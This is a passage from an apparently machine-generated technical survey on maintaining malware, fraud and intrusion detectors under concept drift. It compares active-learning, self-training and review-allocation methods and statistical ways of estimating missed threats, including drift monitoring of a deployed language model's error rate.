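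2. **Unstable boundaries:** If a share q of the drawn classifiers would call an app malicious, two of them disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q is 50% and 18% when q is 90%. Reviewers label the apps with the highest values.
3. **Changed densities:** It gives more weight in training to old apps that are near many new ones. This step selects no cases for review.

A validation period determines how to divide the budget between unfamiliar and unstable apps. Sometimes the whole budget goes to unstable apps, which makes the selection similar to uncertainty sampling. Han and colleagues note that the division may be wrong if the kind of drift later changes.

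ALPHA's estimate of η misses an important kind of drift, in which malware has the same features as benign apps. The bound counts a case as outside the training data's range if its combination of features and label is new, so it would include this malware however many benign apps share its features. But ALPHA does not have the labels of new apps, so it estimates η from their features alone and would treat the malware as within range. This rule would also miss app D from the earlier example.

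On the AndroZoo data with Drebin's features and 50 labels a month, ALPHA missed 47% of malware, compared with 59% for uncertainty sampling, but its false positive rate was about twice as high (0.75% against 0.37%). In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues removed one step at a time.

| Version of ALPHA | Malware missed, 50 labels | Malware missed, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44.4% | 40.3% |
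| Without selecting unfamiliar apps | 57.4% | 45.9% |
| Without selecting unstable apps | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| Without reweighting | 61.7% | 56.9% |

Selecting unstable apps made almost no difference here, and the version without reweighting did no better than uncertainty sampling. With 50 labels, reweighting helped a lot only when reviewers had also labelled unfamiliar apps. This is probably because a few labels from a newly crowded region have little influence until training gives them more weight.

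With HCC's encoder, ALPHA's advantage mostly disappeared. At 50 labels a month, ALPHA missed 38.5% of malware and the pseudo-loss missed 40.4%, a smaller gap than the variation of about six points between ALPHA's own runs. At 400 labels, ALPHA, the pseudo-loss and uncertainty sampling all missed about 32%. A good encoder may already provide much of ALPHA's benefit.

### Starting again or continuing from old weights

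New labels can have little effect because there are so few of them. Chen and colleagues began with 30,533 labelled apps, so 200 new ones made up less than 1% of the training data. A cold start trains a new model from scratch on all the apps, so the new ones barely influence it. A warm start continues training from the previous model's weights. That model already fits the old apps, so its largest errors are on the new ones, and these errors cause most of the change in the weights.

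For a neural network with uncertainty sampling and 200 labels a month, a warm start lowered the share of missed malware on APIGraph from 19.7% to 15.9% but raised the false positive rate from 0.39% to 0.59%. Chen and colleagues conclude that warm starts are better for neural networks. A large exception in their results is the rebuilt version of CADE, which missed 30% of malware after cold starts and 43% after warm ones on the AndroZoo data with 400 labels a month.

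Settings that suit the first model may also be wrong for later updates. In the appendix of *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, models that scored almost equally on data from the training year performed differently once monthly updates began, and simpler models handled drift better. An operator should therefore choose settings by replaying several months of selection and retraining in chronological order.

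### Keeping every label or only recent ones

Removing old cases also gives new labels more influence. In *Is It Overkill?*, a detector kept up with new malware by training on only the last three months, but every app in that study had a label. With 50 labels a month, a three-month window would contain 150 reviewed apps. If reviewers chose them at random and 10% of apps were malicious, only about 15 of the 150 would be malware.

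Industry partners told Chow and colleagues that old malware also comes back, and a detector may no longer recognise it if the old examples have been discarded. Minnei and colleagues suggest a moving window for long-running systems, mainly to keep the training data manageable, but they keep every label in their experiments. ALPHA's reweighting is a compromise that keeps old cases but reduces the influence of those that no longer resemble new ones.

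### Training on the detector's own labels

Reviewers leave most cases unlabelled. In self-training, the detector labels the ones it is confident about and adds these "pseudo-labels" to the training data as if they were true.

A toy example shows when retraining a detector on its own verdicts works. The detector reduces each app to one number and puts its boundary at 5, halfway between the average benign app, at 0, and the average malicious app, at 10. If malware moves to 8, then 6, then 4, and the detector retrains each month on its latest verdicts, the boundary moves to 4, then 3, then 2. The detector catches all the malware, whereas one with a fixed boundary would miss it in the third month.

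But suppose the malware jumps from 10 to 4 in one month. The detector labels it benign and is then retrained on that wrong label. If one app in ten is malicious, the average of the apps labelled benign rises to 0.4. The old malware still averages 10, so the boundary moves to 5.2, further from the new malware. The next model makes the same error with more confidence. A confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because the detector was already confident when it first made the error.

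DroidEvolver, an early system of this kind, updated several linear models with their own verdicts so that nobody had to label new apps. Alam and colleagues report that when a later study tested it with a realistic share of malware, its accuracy collapsed as its errors accumulated. Minnei and colleagues tested newer detectors and found that every version trained only on its own labels did worse than a detector that was never retrained. For Windows files, recall fell from 57% to between 47% and 52%.

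### ADAPT's separate thresholds

ADAPT is meant to prevent this by requiring more confidence for benign labels than for malicious ones. The best starting thresholds on APIGraph were 96% to 98% for benign labels and 63% to 70% for malicious ones. Malware writers have a reason to make their apps look harmless, while ordinary developers have no reason to make theirs look malicious. An app labelled malicious with moderate confidence may therefore be a useful example of malware that has started to change.

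Each month, ADAPT updates both thresholds. If τ is the current threshold for a class and μ is the average confidence of the new verdicts for that class, the new threshold is

λμ + (1 − λ)τ.

With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 70% and an average confidence of 60%, the new threshold is 65%. The lower threshold keeps changed malware in the training data when confidence declines, but it also admits more errors. To limit overconfidence, ADAPT adds copies of apps altered in ways that leave the verdict unchanged, and blends pairs of apps and their labels.

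Alam and colleagues tested three kinds of model on five datasets. For each dataset, the table compares the model that scored highest with ADAPT to the same model without updates and to one retrained on true labels for every case.

| Data | Model | F1 without updates | F1 with ADAPT | F1 with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2019–2021 | XGBoost | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Android, APIGraph | Neural network | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
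| Windows, EMBER | XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Windows, BODMAS | XGBoost | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PDF | Random forest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are large gains for a method that needs no new reviews, and they seem to contradict Minnei and colleagues' results. But Minnei and colleagues tested simpler forms of self-training without ADAPT's other safeguards. Some rival methods in Alam and colleagues' experiments failed badly, and one flagged 92% of benign Windows files.

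ADAPT still missed 57% of malware in the newer Android data. On APIGraph, its malware labels became less accurate over time, especially after four years, and XGBoost's false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. At the invented service with a million cases a day, that increase would add almost 13,000 false flags daily.

Reviewing a few apps improves detection much more. On the newer Android data, 50 labels a month chosen by uncertainty gave an F1 of 0.813, and adding ADAPT raised it to 0.817. The detector trained on reviewed labels also beat the one in the table that received true labels for every app, so the latter's F1 of 0.68 is not an upper limit. This may be because reviewed labels accumulate, while ADAPT's procedure combines the original data with only the latest month's labels.

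### When 10% of the labels was almost enough

Minnei and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Android and Windows files. The Android data, from the ELSA collection, had one malicious app for every nine benign ones. The Windows data combined two releases of EMBER, with 1.5 million files split about equally between malicious and benign. They labelled between 1% and 10% of each monthly or quarterly batch and then retrained.

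BADGE was the best rule overall. It estimates how much each case would change the classifier, and in which direction, if the current verdict were correct. It then chooses cases that would cause large and varied changes, which avoids using the budget on near-duplicates. The table shows average recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Labels used for retraining | Android, linear | Android, random forest | Windows, random forest |
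|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 71.9% | 56.6% |
| 1%, random | 72.9% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| 1%, uncertainty by entropy | 76.0% | 72.5% | 59.4% |
| 1%, BADGE | 78.6% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| 10%, random | 76.6% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| 10%, uncertainty by entropy | 82.3% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 10%, BADGE | 83.5% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |

Retraining on a well-chosen 10% of the labels came close to matching retraining on all of them, though the Android random forest remained 2.5 points short. At 1%, uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice on Windows files, probably because it concentrated on one narrow region near the decision boundary while a random sample covered the new files more widely. At the smallest budgets, CoreSet, which selects only for variety by choosing cases as far apart as possible and ignores the detector's verdicts, often did worse than no retraining.

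Adding self-training to BADGE helped when reviewers labelled less than 2% of a batch. With larger budgets, it added little and sometimes did harm. The detector was partly updated on the reviewers' labels before it produced pseudo-labels. Minnei and colleagues report the best of several combinations for each dataset, which probably exaggerates the benefit an operator could expect.

Labelling even 10% can be a lot of work. The Windows data would need roughly 6,000 labels a month, and the invented service would need 100,000 a day, 50 times what its reviewers can handle.

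### Why similar budgets did not stop the decline on Hypercube

Herzog and colleagues labelled 400 apps a month on Hypercube, and F1 still fell. Ten per cent of the Android apps in Minnei and colleagues' test comes to about 460 a month. The different results therefore can't be explained by the number of labels, or by the share of malware, which was about 10% in both. The share of malware may help explain the strong Windows results, since half of those files were malicious and even a random sample contained thousands of them.

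Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. Minnei and colleagues compared average recall with that of a fully labelled detector, and the gap can stay small while both detectors' recall falls. They also fixed the false positive rate at 1%, which removes the problem of an outdated decision threshold. Suppose malware scores fall from 0.8 to 0.4 while benign scores stay below 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would miss all the malware, but one chosen to give 1% false positives would still catch it. An operator would need recent labelled benign cases to find that threshold.

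The Android test may also have contained less drift than it appears to. Minnei and colleagues give the training period as 2017 to 2021 and the test period as January 2020 to June 2022. The dates could be a misprint, but if they are correct, the initial detector was trained on apps from the same years as eight of the ten test quarters. That would make the data unsuitable for judging how well new labels help a detector keep up with new threats.

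The choice of apps is probably the most important difference, since Herzog and colleagues saw much less decline on older Android collections. Hypercube includes malware that only two antivirus products detect. Chow and colleagues found that requiring four detections would exclude over 56% of the apps in AndroZoo that at least one product flags. Chen and colleagues required more than 15 detections for malware and none for benign apps in their AndroZoo collection, which leaves out most of the doubtful cases.

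Even results under the name Hypercube are not always comparable, since *DRMD* (2025) used a version with a threshold of four. Running Hypercube with a label for every app would show how much of the decline in F1 better selection could prevent. Any decline that remained would have to come from the features, the model or the labels themselves.

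## Dividing reviews between correcting errors and learning

Correcting today's errors can conflict with improving tomorrow's detector. Suppose a fraud investigator can check only one of two payments, and the system will allow every unchecked payment. Payment A is for €900 and resembles no other. Payment B is for €20 and belongs to a new group of near-identical payments, with 80 more due tomorrow and 160 the day after. A and B each have a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and the payments in B's group are either all fraudulent or all genuine. If the investigator checks B and finds fraud, the retrained detector will catch half of the group's later payments.

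| Expected loss prevented | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | €450 | €10 |
| Tomorrow | €0 | €400 |
| The day after | €0 | €800 |
| Total | €450 | €1,210 |

Counting only today and tomorrow, A is the better choice by €40, but B is far better over three days if the forecast is right. If the attackers abandon this kind of payment tonight, labelling B prevents an expected loss of only €10. B's label is also less valuable if cardholders will soon report the fraud themselves.

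### Card fraud: quick feedback and late labels

Fraud departments tend to put correcting errors ahead of learning. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues modelled a system that ranks each day's payments by their probability of fraud and sends the top 100 to investigators. They considered using some reviews purely for learning, but concluded that a fraud department would not accept this.

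The investigators phone the cardholders, whose answers become training labels the same day. Labels for all other payments arrive seven days later. The system counts a payment as fraud if the customer has reported it by then, and as genuine otherwise.

A week of feedback contains only 700 labels, but they are recent and many are frauds. The late labels cover all payments, about 160,000 a day in the 2013 data, including about 304 frauds. Pooling 16 days of late labels with the feedback would mix 700 reviewed payments with about 2.6 million others. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one random forest on the feedback and another on the late labels, then averaged the two probabilities. The table shows the share of the 100 daily alerts that were frauds.

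| Training labels | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Feedback only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Both, in separate models | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Seven hundred recent labels were therefore more useful than millions of older ones, and separate models made better use of both. This suggests that reviewing likely frauds also improves the detector considerably. However, the test favours such labels because it scores the detector only on the payments it ranks highest, which are the kind investigators reviewed. Even at 69.7%, investigators find about 70 of some 304 frauds a day.

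*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) extends the test to more than 75 million payments. The model trained only on investigators' feedback was good at choosing the top alerts but was the worst of those tested at ranking all payments. A new type of fraud that scored low would not reach the investigators, so their feedback could not correct its score.

The 2017 study also tested the usual correction for a biased sample, which gives less weight to cases that the selection favoured. This made the alerts less precise, because it reduced the influence of the likely frauds that the selection favoured. The correction worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, where selection did not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

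The 2015 study tested adaptation to drift by joining a month from 2013 to a month from 2014, in three combinations. In one, precision fell from 76% to 39% with pooled labels but only from 79% to 59% with separate models. In another, precision fell by about nine points with both methods, and in the third it rose with both. Separate models were more precise throughout, but the evidence that they adapt faster is mixed. The rises may reflect more fraud rather than a better detector, since precision in the 2017 study peaked in the month with the most fraudulent cards.

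*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* does set aside some reviews for learning. Of k daily alerts, k − q go to the riskiest payments and q to payments chosen for exploration. With 0.2% of payments fraudulent, 100 random reviews a day would find about one fraud every five days, so q has to be small. If an operator reserved five of the 100 alerts in the 2013 data for exploration, it would probably miss fewer than four additional frauds a day, because the five lowest-ranked alerts it replaced are likely to be less precise than the average.

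The same study describes adding training data without using any reviews, by labelling some unreviewed payments genuine. This would mislabel about two payments in a random sample of 1,000, but those two could be the new frauds the detector most needs to learn about.

### DRMD: one policy for classifying and referring

The fraud system ranks payments by a fixed rule. DRMD, the malware detector with the highest F1 in Herzog and colleagues' comparison, instead learns when to refer a case. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *DRMD* treats every app as a separate problem with a single decision:

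1. **State:** The model receives the app's features.
2. **Action:** It labels the app benign, labels it malicious or refers it.
3. **Reward:** A right verdict earns points and a wrong one loses the same number. Malware counts ten times as much as a benign app, because about 10% of apps are malicious. Later apps also count for more, in proportion to the months since the first training app.
4. **Update:** One neural network chooses actions and another predicts their reward. Training makes an action more likely if it earned more than predicted, but limits how far each update can change the policy.
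5. **Relabelling:** Reviewers label the referred apps, which join the training data. The model then trains further on a sliding window of the 5,000 newest samples.

The reward for a referral depends on the verdict that the model would otherwise have given. If that verdict would have earned r points and a referral costs c, the reward is

−c − 10r if the verdict would have been right (r > 0),
−c − 0.1r if it would have been wrong (r < 0).

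The table gives the rewards for an app that appears ten months after the first training app, with a referral cost of 0.1. (The paper lists its costs as negative numbers, which its formula would turn into bonuses, but it describes them as penalties.)

| | Malicious app | Benign app |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | +50 | +5 |
| Wrong verdict | −50 | −5 |
| Referral that avoids a wrong verdict | +4.9 | +0.4 |
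| Referral that replaces a right verdict | −500.1 | −50.1 |

Under these rewards, a policy that maximised the reward exactly would never refer an app, because switching to the opposite verdict always scores better than referring. Suppose the model is inclined to label an app benign. If the app is malicious, referring it earns 4.9 points, while labelling it malicious earns 50. If the app is benign, referring it loses 50.1 points, while labelling it malicious loses only 5. DRMD does refer apps in the experiments, presumably because training stops short of the best policy.

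The reward also covers only the current app, not any improvement in next month's verdicts, so the policy does not learn to refer an app for its value as training data. In the example of the two payments, the group behind B would not make the policy more likely to choose it for review. Learning from referrals is a useful by-product, although the paper describes DRMD as optimising a long-term trade-off.

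### How much DRMD gained

The experiments used the Transcendent dataset for 2014 to 2018 and a version of Hypercube for 2021 to 2023, with the first year of each for training. The developers tried two feature sets, the 10,000 most informative Drebin features and Ramda's list of 379 permissions and other properties. The baselines were Drebin, DeepDrebin and DRMD's network with ordinary supervised training. In the table, AUT is the area under the monthly F1 curve, multiplied by 100, and each gain is the difference from the best baseline. The last three columns show results for DRMD with a referral cost of 0.1 and retraining on the apps it referred.

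| Data and features | AUT without reviews | Gain | Referrals per month | AUT with referrals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 60.8 | −3.7 | 8 | 62.5 | +0.6 |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 44.4 | +10.5 | 947 | 67.4 | +42.5 |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 58.0 | +5.4 | 7 | 59.2 | −0.7 |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 49.7 | +8.6 | 460 | 66.0 | +8.8 |

Across three referral costs, DRMD with retraining gained an average of 11.6 points, but the average was 22.9 with Ramda's features and only 0.2 with Drebin's. The largest gain was over a baseline with an AUT of about 25, so it partly reflects how badly the other detectors did with those features. The developers ran each setting once, so small differences are unreliable.

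The number of referrals also varied far too much for a team with a fixed capacity. With the same cost of 0.1, it ranged from 7 to 947 a month. Raising the cost from 0 to 1 on Hypercube with Drebin's features cut referrals from 53 to 5.

Another version of DRMD labels a fixed number of apps each month. If the policy refers too few, the system adds the apps it is most uncertain about from the rest. If the policy refers too many, the reviewers label only some of them. At 400 labels a month, AUT on Hypercube with Drebin's features rose to 79.0. The policy referred only 31 apps a month, so uncertainty sampling chose more than 90% of the apps that were labelled.

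The paper also reports results for a simpler arrangement, in which DRMD only classifies and uncertainty alone decides which apps to withhold and which to label. With 400 labels a month, this scored 77.4 when it withheld no verdicts and 79.8 when it withheld 50 a month. The learned referrals scored 79.0 with 31 withheld, about what one would expect from uncertainty alone. On Transcendent with Drebin's features, they did slightly worse, scoring 74.4 with 54 withheld, while uncertainty alone scored 76.1 with 50. The best baseline there beat the learned policy by 7 points. These results support the classifier more than they support learning when to refer.

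### PairAudit: testing a change to the review queue

PairAudit, Tao and Jiang's method for intrusion detectors, uses its whole budget to correct errors in the current batch. Its ordinary queue contains the H cases on which the detector is least certain. It also uses a second score to find confident errors, comparing the detector's prediction for each network record with its predictions for connected records.

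Disagreement between connected records is not always suspicious. For example, a legitimate shared server may be connected to many infected devices. PairAudit therefore learns which combinations of predictions are normal for records with given features, and gives unusual combinations a high score. In the four main tasks, it also puts records that the detector labelled benign ahead of those it labelled attacks, to find attacks the detector missed.

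The system proposes to replace a third of the queue with high-scoring cases from outside it. Before making the whole exchange, it tests a random sample:

1. It pairs each candidate with one of the queued cases that the candidates would replace.
2. Reviewers label both cases in a randomly chosen pair. The pair scores +1 if the detector was wrong only about the candidate, −1 if it was wrong only about the queued case and 0 otherwise.
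3. After a batch of pairs, a statistical model estimates the probability that the remaining candidates contain more errors than the cases they would replace.
4. If this probability is at least 95% and at least three pairs have produced a winner, the system makes the rest of the exchange. If it is below 5%, the system refuses. In between, reviewers label more pairs, and the system refuses if the last check is still undecided.

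The test uses reviews that could have corrected other errors, so PairAudit counts them against the same budget. The table shows the breakdown of 1,000 reviews when the system decides after 25 pairs.

| Cases reviewed | Exchange accepted | Exchange refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of 25 pairs | 50 | 50 |
| Remaining candidates | 308 | 0 |
| Queued cases they would replace | 0 | 308 |
| Rest of the original queue | 642 | 642 |
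| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the fourth row, the original queue would have included 667 cases. The test leaves out 25 of them, and any errors among those 25 count against the method. The 25 audited candidates can offset some of this loss, because reviewers correct any errors they find in them even if the system rejects the exchange.

Random sampling makes the test useful under drift because the audited pairs are a fair sample of the batch, no matter how much the batch differs from the training data. But the 95% figure comes from a simplified model and does not guarantee that 95% of accepted exchanges will help.

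### Gains on unseen attacks

Tao and Jiang tested PairAudit on four intrusion datasets, leaving one type of attack out of each detector's training data. Reviewers could label 10% of the records. The figures are averages over several trained detectors, with 600 random audit orders per detector.

| Dataset and unseen attack | Reviews | Errors corrected, original queue | Errors corrected, PairAudit | Change for the unseen attack |
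|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, fuzzing | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | +106 |
| CICIDS, Hulk denial of service | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | +831 |
| X-IIoTID, ransom denial of service | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | +461 |
| TON, cross-site scripting | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | +102 |

In every task, PairAudit's gain on unseen attacks exceeded its overall gain because it corrected fewer errors on familiar cases. On X-IIoTID, it corrected 461 more errors on the new attack but 121 fewer on the others. On CICIDS and TON, Trust Score corrected more errors in total than PairAudit, without any paired reviews. Trust Score compares a case's distance from its predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class.

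PairAudit accepted the exchange in all 21,600 runs on these tasks, so these runs do not show whether it would reject a bad one. Tao and Jiang tested this on a network of physics authors, where the candidate cases were worse than the original queue. PairAudit rejected the exchange in all 1,800 runs after 66 reviews, about 5% of the budget. The original queue corrected 1,120 errors on average. PairAudit corrected 23 fewer (1,097), and an exchange without a test corrected 257 fewer (863).

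Less obvious cases are harder for PairAudit. When Tao and Jiang removed the information about neighbouring records from the TON score, PairAudit accepted the exchange in about half the runs. The audits used 31% of the budget on average, and PairAudit corrected 40 fewer errors than the original queue. In 20% of the runs, it accepted the exchange even though returning to the original queue would have corrected more errors.

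The detector stays frozen throughout these experiments. On X-IIoTID, reviewers corrected hundreds of errors on one type of attack, but the detector would make the same errors in the next batch. A retrained detector might have needed only a few of those labels to recognise the attack, which would have left more reviews for other cases. PairAudit's count of corrections does not measure this benefit.

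The tests were favourable in other ways. Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. The unseen attack made up 35% of the X-IIoTID records, far more than an operator would normally expect. In another test, where the unseen attack made up only 1% of the records, PairAudit still corrected 59 more errors than the original queue, including 20 on that attack. But reviewers could again label 10% of the records, while the invented service with a million cases a day can review only 0.2%.

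### What each method assumes about the next period

The three approaches use similar reviews for different aims, so their results are not directly comparable.

| | Card-fraud feedback | DRMD | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | Frauds among the day's top alerts | Reward for the current verdict or referral | Errors corrected in the current batch |
| Use of the labels | Daily retraining | Monthly retraining | Correction only |
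| What must stay similar | Frauds from recent weeks and the next day's | The newest training apps and the next month's | Nothing between batches for the audit itself |
| Main risk under drift | New frauds score too low to reach investigators | The policy refers too few new threats, or too many cases to review | The detector repeats its errors |

PairAudit needs no assumptions about the next batch because it tests every exchange on the current batch, which must be complete before reviews begin. The other two systems can improve over time, but only if the labels they collect remain relevant long enough.

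None of the three would distinguish between payments A and B for the reasons in the opening example. The fraud system ranks payments by probability, which is 50% for both. PairAudit counts either correction as one point. DRMD's reward depends on an app's label and date, not on the money at stake or the number of similar cases to come. Lykouris and Weng's second queue for content moderation admits cases for the value of their labels, but it assumes the costs of each type of case never change. When threats drift, that value depends on how many similar cases will arrive before the attackers change again, and none of these studies tests a method for predicting it.

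## Estimating errors among cases nobody reviewed

Reviewing cases to correct errors or supply training data reveals little about how many threats the detector misses. If the model's scores helped to choose the reviewed cases, a plain average of their errors is a biased estimate of the overall error rate (*Active Testing*, 2021; *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025).

At the invented service with 1,000,000 cases a day, the detector misses 50 harmful cases among the 989,060 it does not flag. Suppose 40 of them are among the 50,000 borderline cases, the unflagged cases closest to the threshold, and the other ten are among the 939,060 that the detector confidently labels benign. Reviewing 2,000 borderline cases finds 1.6 misses on average, a rate of 0.08%. Applying that rate to all unflagged cases gives 791 misses, about sixteen times the true number. Applying it only to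 the borderline cases gives the correct 40 but omits the other ten. If recall then falls to 80% and the detector confidently labels all 150 newly missed cases benign, the reviews will still find 1.6 misses on average.

### Weighting each review by its chance of selection

The standard correction gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be reviewed. If π_i is the chance that case i is selected, and m_i is 1 if the case is a miss and 0 otherwise, then

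estimated number of misses = Σ m_i / π_i, summed over the reviewed cases.

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random cases from each group. A borderline case has a 2% chance of selection, so each miss found there counts as 50 misses. A confident case has a chance of about one in 939, so each miss found there counts as about 939. The estimate is correct on average because a miss with selection probability π_i adds 1/π_i to the estimate if selected and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is one.

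This argument fails when π_i is zero. A miss that can never be selected adds nothing to the estimate, and reweighting the other cases cannot correct for it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) therefore requires every case to have a positive chance of selection.

A very small chance of review avoids the bias but can still give misleading results. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, choose cases partly by uncertainty and partly at random, so that every unlabelled case keeps at least half the chance it would have under random selection. They tested this on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent, and estimated the share of fraud from labels for 2.5% of the payments. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in only 65% of 1,000 runs. The figure was 82% for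 an older method that also used the model to choose cases, and 63% for the method in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026). Two methods that selected payments at random reached 92%.

The initial model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of these frauds produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. Each of the 39 could have had as little as a 1.25% chance of being selected. If they all had that chance, about 61% of samples would contain none of them, compared with 37% under random selection.

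### How many random reviews it takes to find a miss

Random reviews avoid this problem but find very few misses, about one per 20,000 unflagged cases at the service, or one per 5,000 after recall falls to 80%. Even at 80% recall, randomly reviewing 2,000 unflagged cases, a whole day's budget, finds 0.4 misses on average and none on 67% of days, so one day without a miss is very weak evidence that the detector is working.

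If a share p of the cases are misses, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table applies the bound to the service. The recall column assumes the operator knows that the flags contain 950 harmful cases a day.

| Reviews without a miss | Days of the full budget | Upper bound on daily misses | Recall is at least | Chance of finding no miss if there are 50 a day |
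|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,480 | 39% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 148 | 87% | 36% |
| 60,000 | 30 | 49 | 95% | 5% |

Even a detector with 95% recall would therefore rarely pass the 30-day test without a miss. An operator who only wants to notice a fall to 80% needs less time. Over 20 days, random reviews would find about two misses at 95% recall and eight at 80%. An alarm triggered by five or more misses would detect the fall 91% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if recall had fallen to 80%, using the same number of reviews on random flagged cases instead would have found almost 3,000 harmful cases.

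Few operators would accept that. If they set aside 200 reviews a day for random audits, 30 days without a miss would show only that recall was at least 66%. The bound also applies only to the average over the 30 days. A new attack that caused 500 misses a day for the last three days would raise that average by only 50 misses a day.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in ordinary work. Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers who wrongly label 5% of benign files malicious. At that rate, 2,000 random reviews would make about 100 benign files look like misses. With recall at 95%, the same reviews would include only 0.1 real misses on average. An operator would have to investigate each apparent miss again, much more carefully, before counting it.

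### What stratified sampling can save

Stratified sampling divides cases into groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for estimating how much forbidden content a platform leaves visible. A classifier sorts the visible comments into bins, people label a random sample from each bin, and the platform weights the results by bin size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide the labels.

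The table compares three ways of using 2,000 reviews at the invented service. The standard deviation shows how far one day's estimate typically lies from its own average.

| Unflagged cases reviewed | Average estimate, 50 misses | Standard deviation | Average estimate, 200 misses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 borderline | 40 | 31 | 40 | 31 |
| 1,000 borderline, 1,000 confident | 50 | 107 | 200 | 390 |
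| 2,000 at random | 50 | 157 | 200 | 315 |

Reviewing only borderline cases gives the most stable estimate, but it is also the most misleading. Before recall falls, the stratified sample is as precise as about 4,300 random reviews. Afterwards it is only as precise as about 1,300, because most misses are in the larger stratum, where reviewers label few cases. The stratified estimate is still right on average, but its gain in precision over random review depended on misses staying near the threshold.

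Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine strata with importance sampling, which gives cases that look more likely to be errors a higher chance of selection within each stratum. They tested the combination on 342,035 cases from a proprietary dataset, where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time. With 500 labels, stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, importance sampling was 4.2 times as efficient, and the combination was 6.3 times as efficient, so it did as well as about 3,200 random labels.

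With 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly better than the combination (4.9 times against 4.5), but the difference was well within the margin of error. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. The published gains come from selected configurations in a larger set of experiments, so an operator who chooses strata in advance might gain less. Errors in the proprietary data were also almost 90 times as common as misses among the service's unflagged cases. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro leave adapting the weights to a changing distribution for future work.

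### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Another way to save labels is to have a model guess the missing ones and use human labels to correct its average error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this idea into an alarm:

1. At each step, people label a few randomly drawn cases, and a second model guesses the labels of others.
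2. The system uses the guesses to estimate how often the monitored model is wrong on the unlabelled cases.
3. It corrects this estimate by the difference between the true and guessed error rates on the labelled cases.
4. It calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error rate plus a chosen tolerance.

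If the guesses imply a 10% error rate on the unlabelled cases, and an 8% rate on labelled cases where people find 12%, the corrected estimate is 10 + (12 − 8) = 14%. In general, with a weight w on the guesses,

estimate = w × (guessed error rate, unlabelled) + (true error rate, labelled) − w × (guessed error rate, labelled).

However bad the guesses are, the two guessed rates are equal on average, so they cancel and leave the true error rate. Good guesses make the estimate less variable. The system sets w from earlier data, and if the guesses have been useless, w should be close to zero.

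The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every case. If the average error rate never exceeds the permitted level, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, which was 25% in most of the experiments. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the distribution changes, but it requires a random sample of labels at every step, which labels from referred cases would not provide.

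In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added harder questions that the model could not answer, and its average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. The alarm was fastest with guesses from GPT-4.1, the strongest of the five labelling models they compared, but it still came at step 450 on average, 170 steps after the error rate had crossed the limit.

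### Why rare, hidden attacks defeat the alarm

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes the same limitation in another family of sequential tests.

Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay when the shift is present from the start. Suppose the invented service should raise an alarm when misses exceed 100 a day, and the true number is 200. With human labels alone and a 20% allowance for false alarms, the formula gives about 84,000 random reviews, or 42 days of the full budget. This assumes the operator already knows the normal miss rate exactly.

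An attack that begins later takes longer to detect because the alarm tracks the average since monitoring began. If the service has had 50 misses a day for 300 days and the number jumps to 200, the average takes another 150 days to reach 100. This delay would occur even if somebody labelled every case. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

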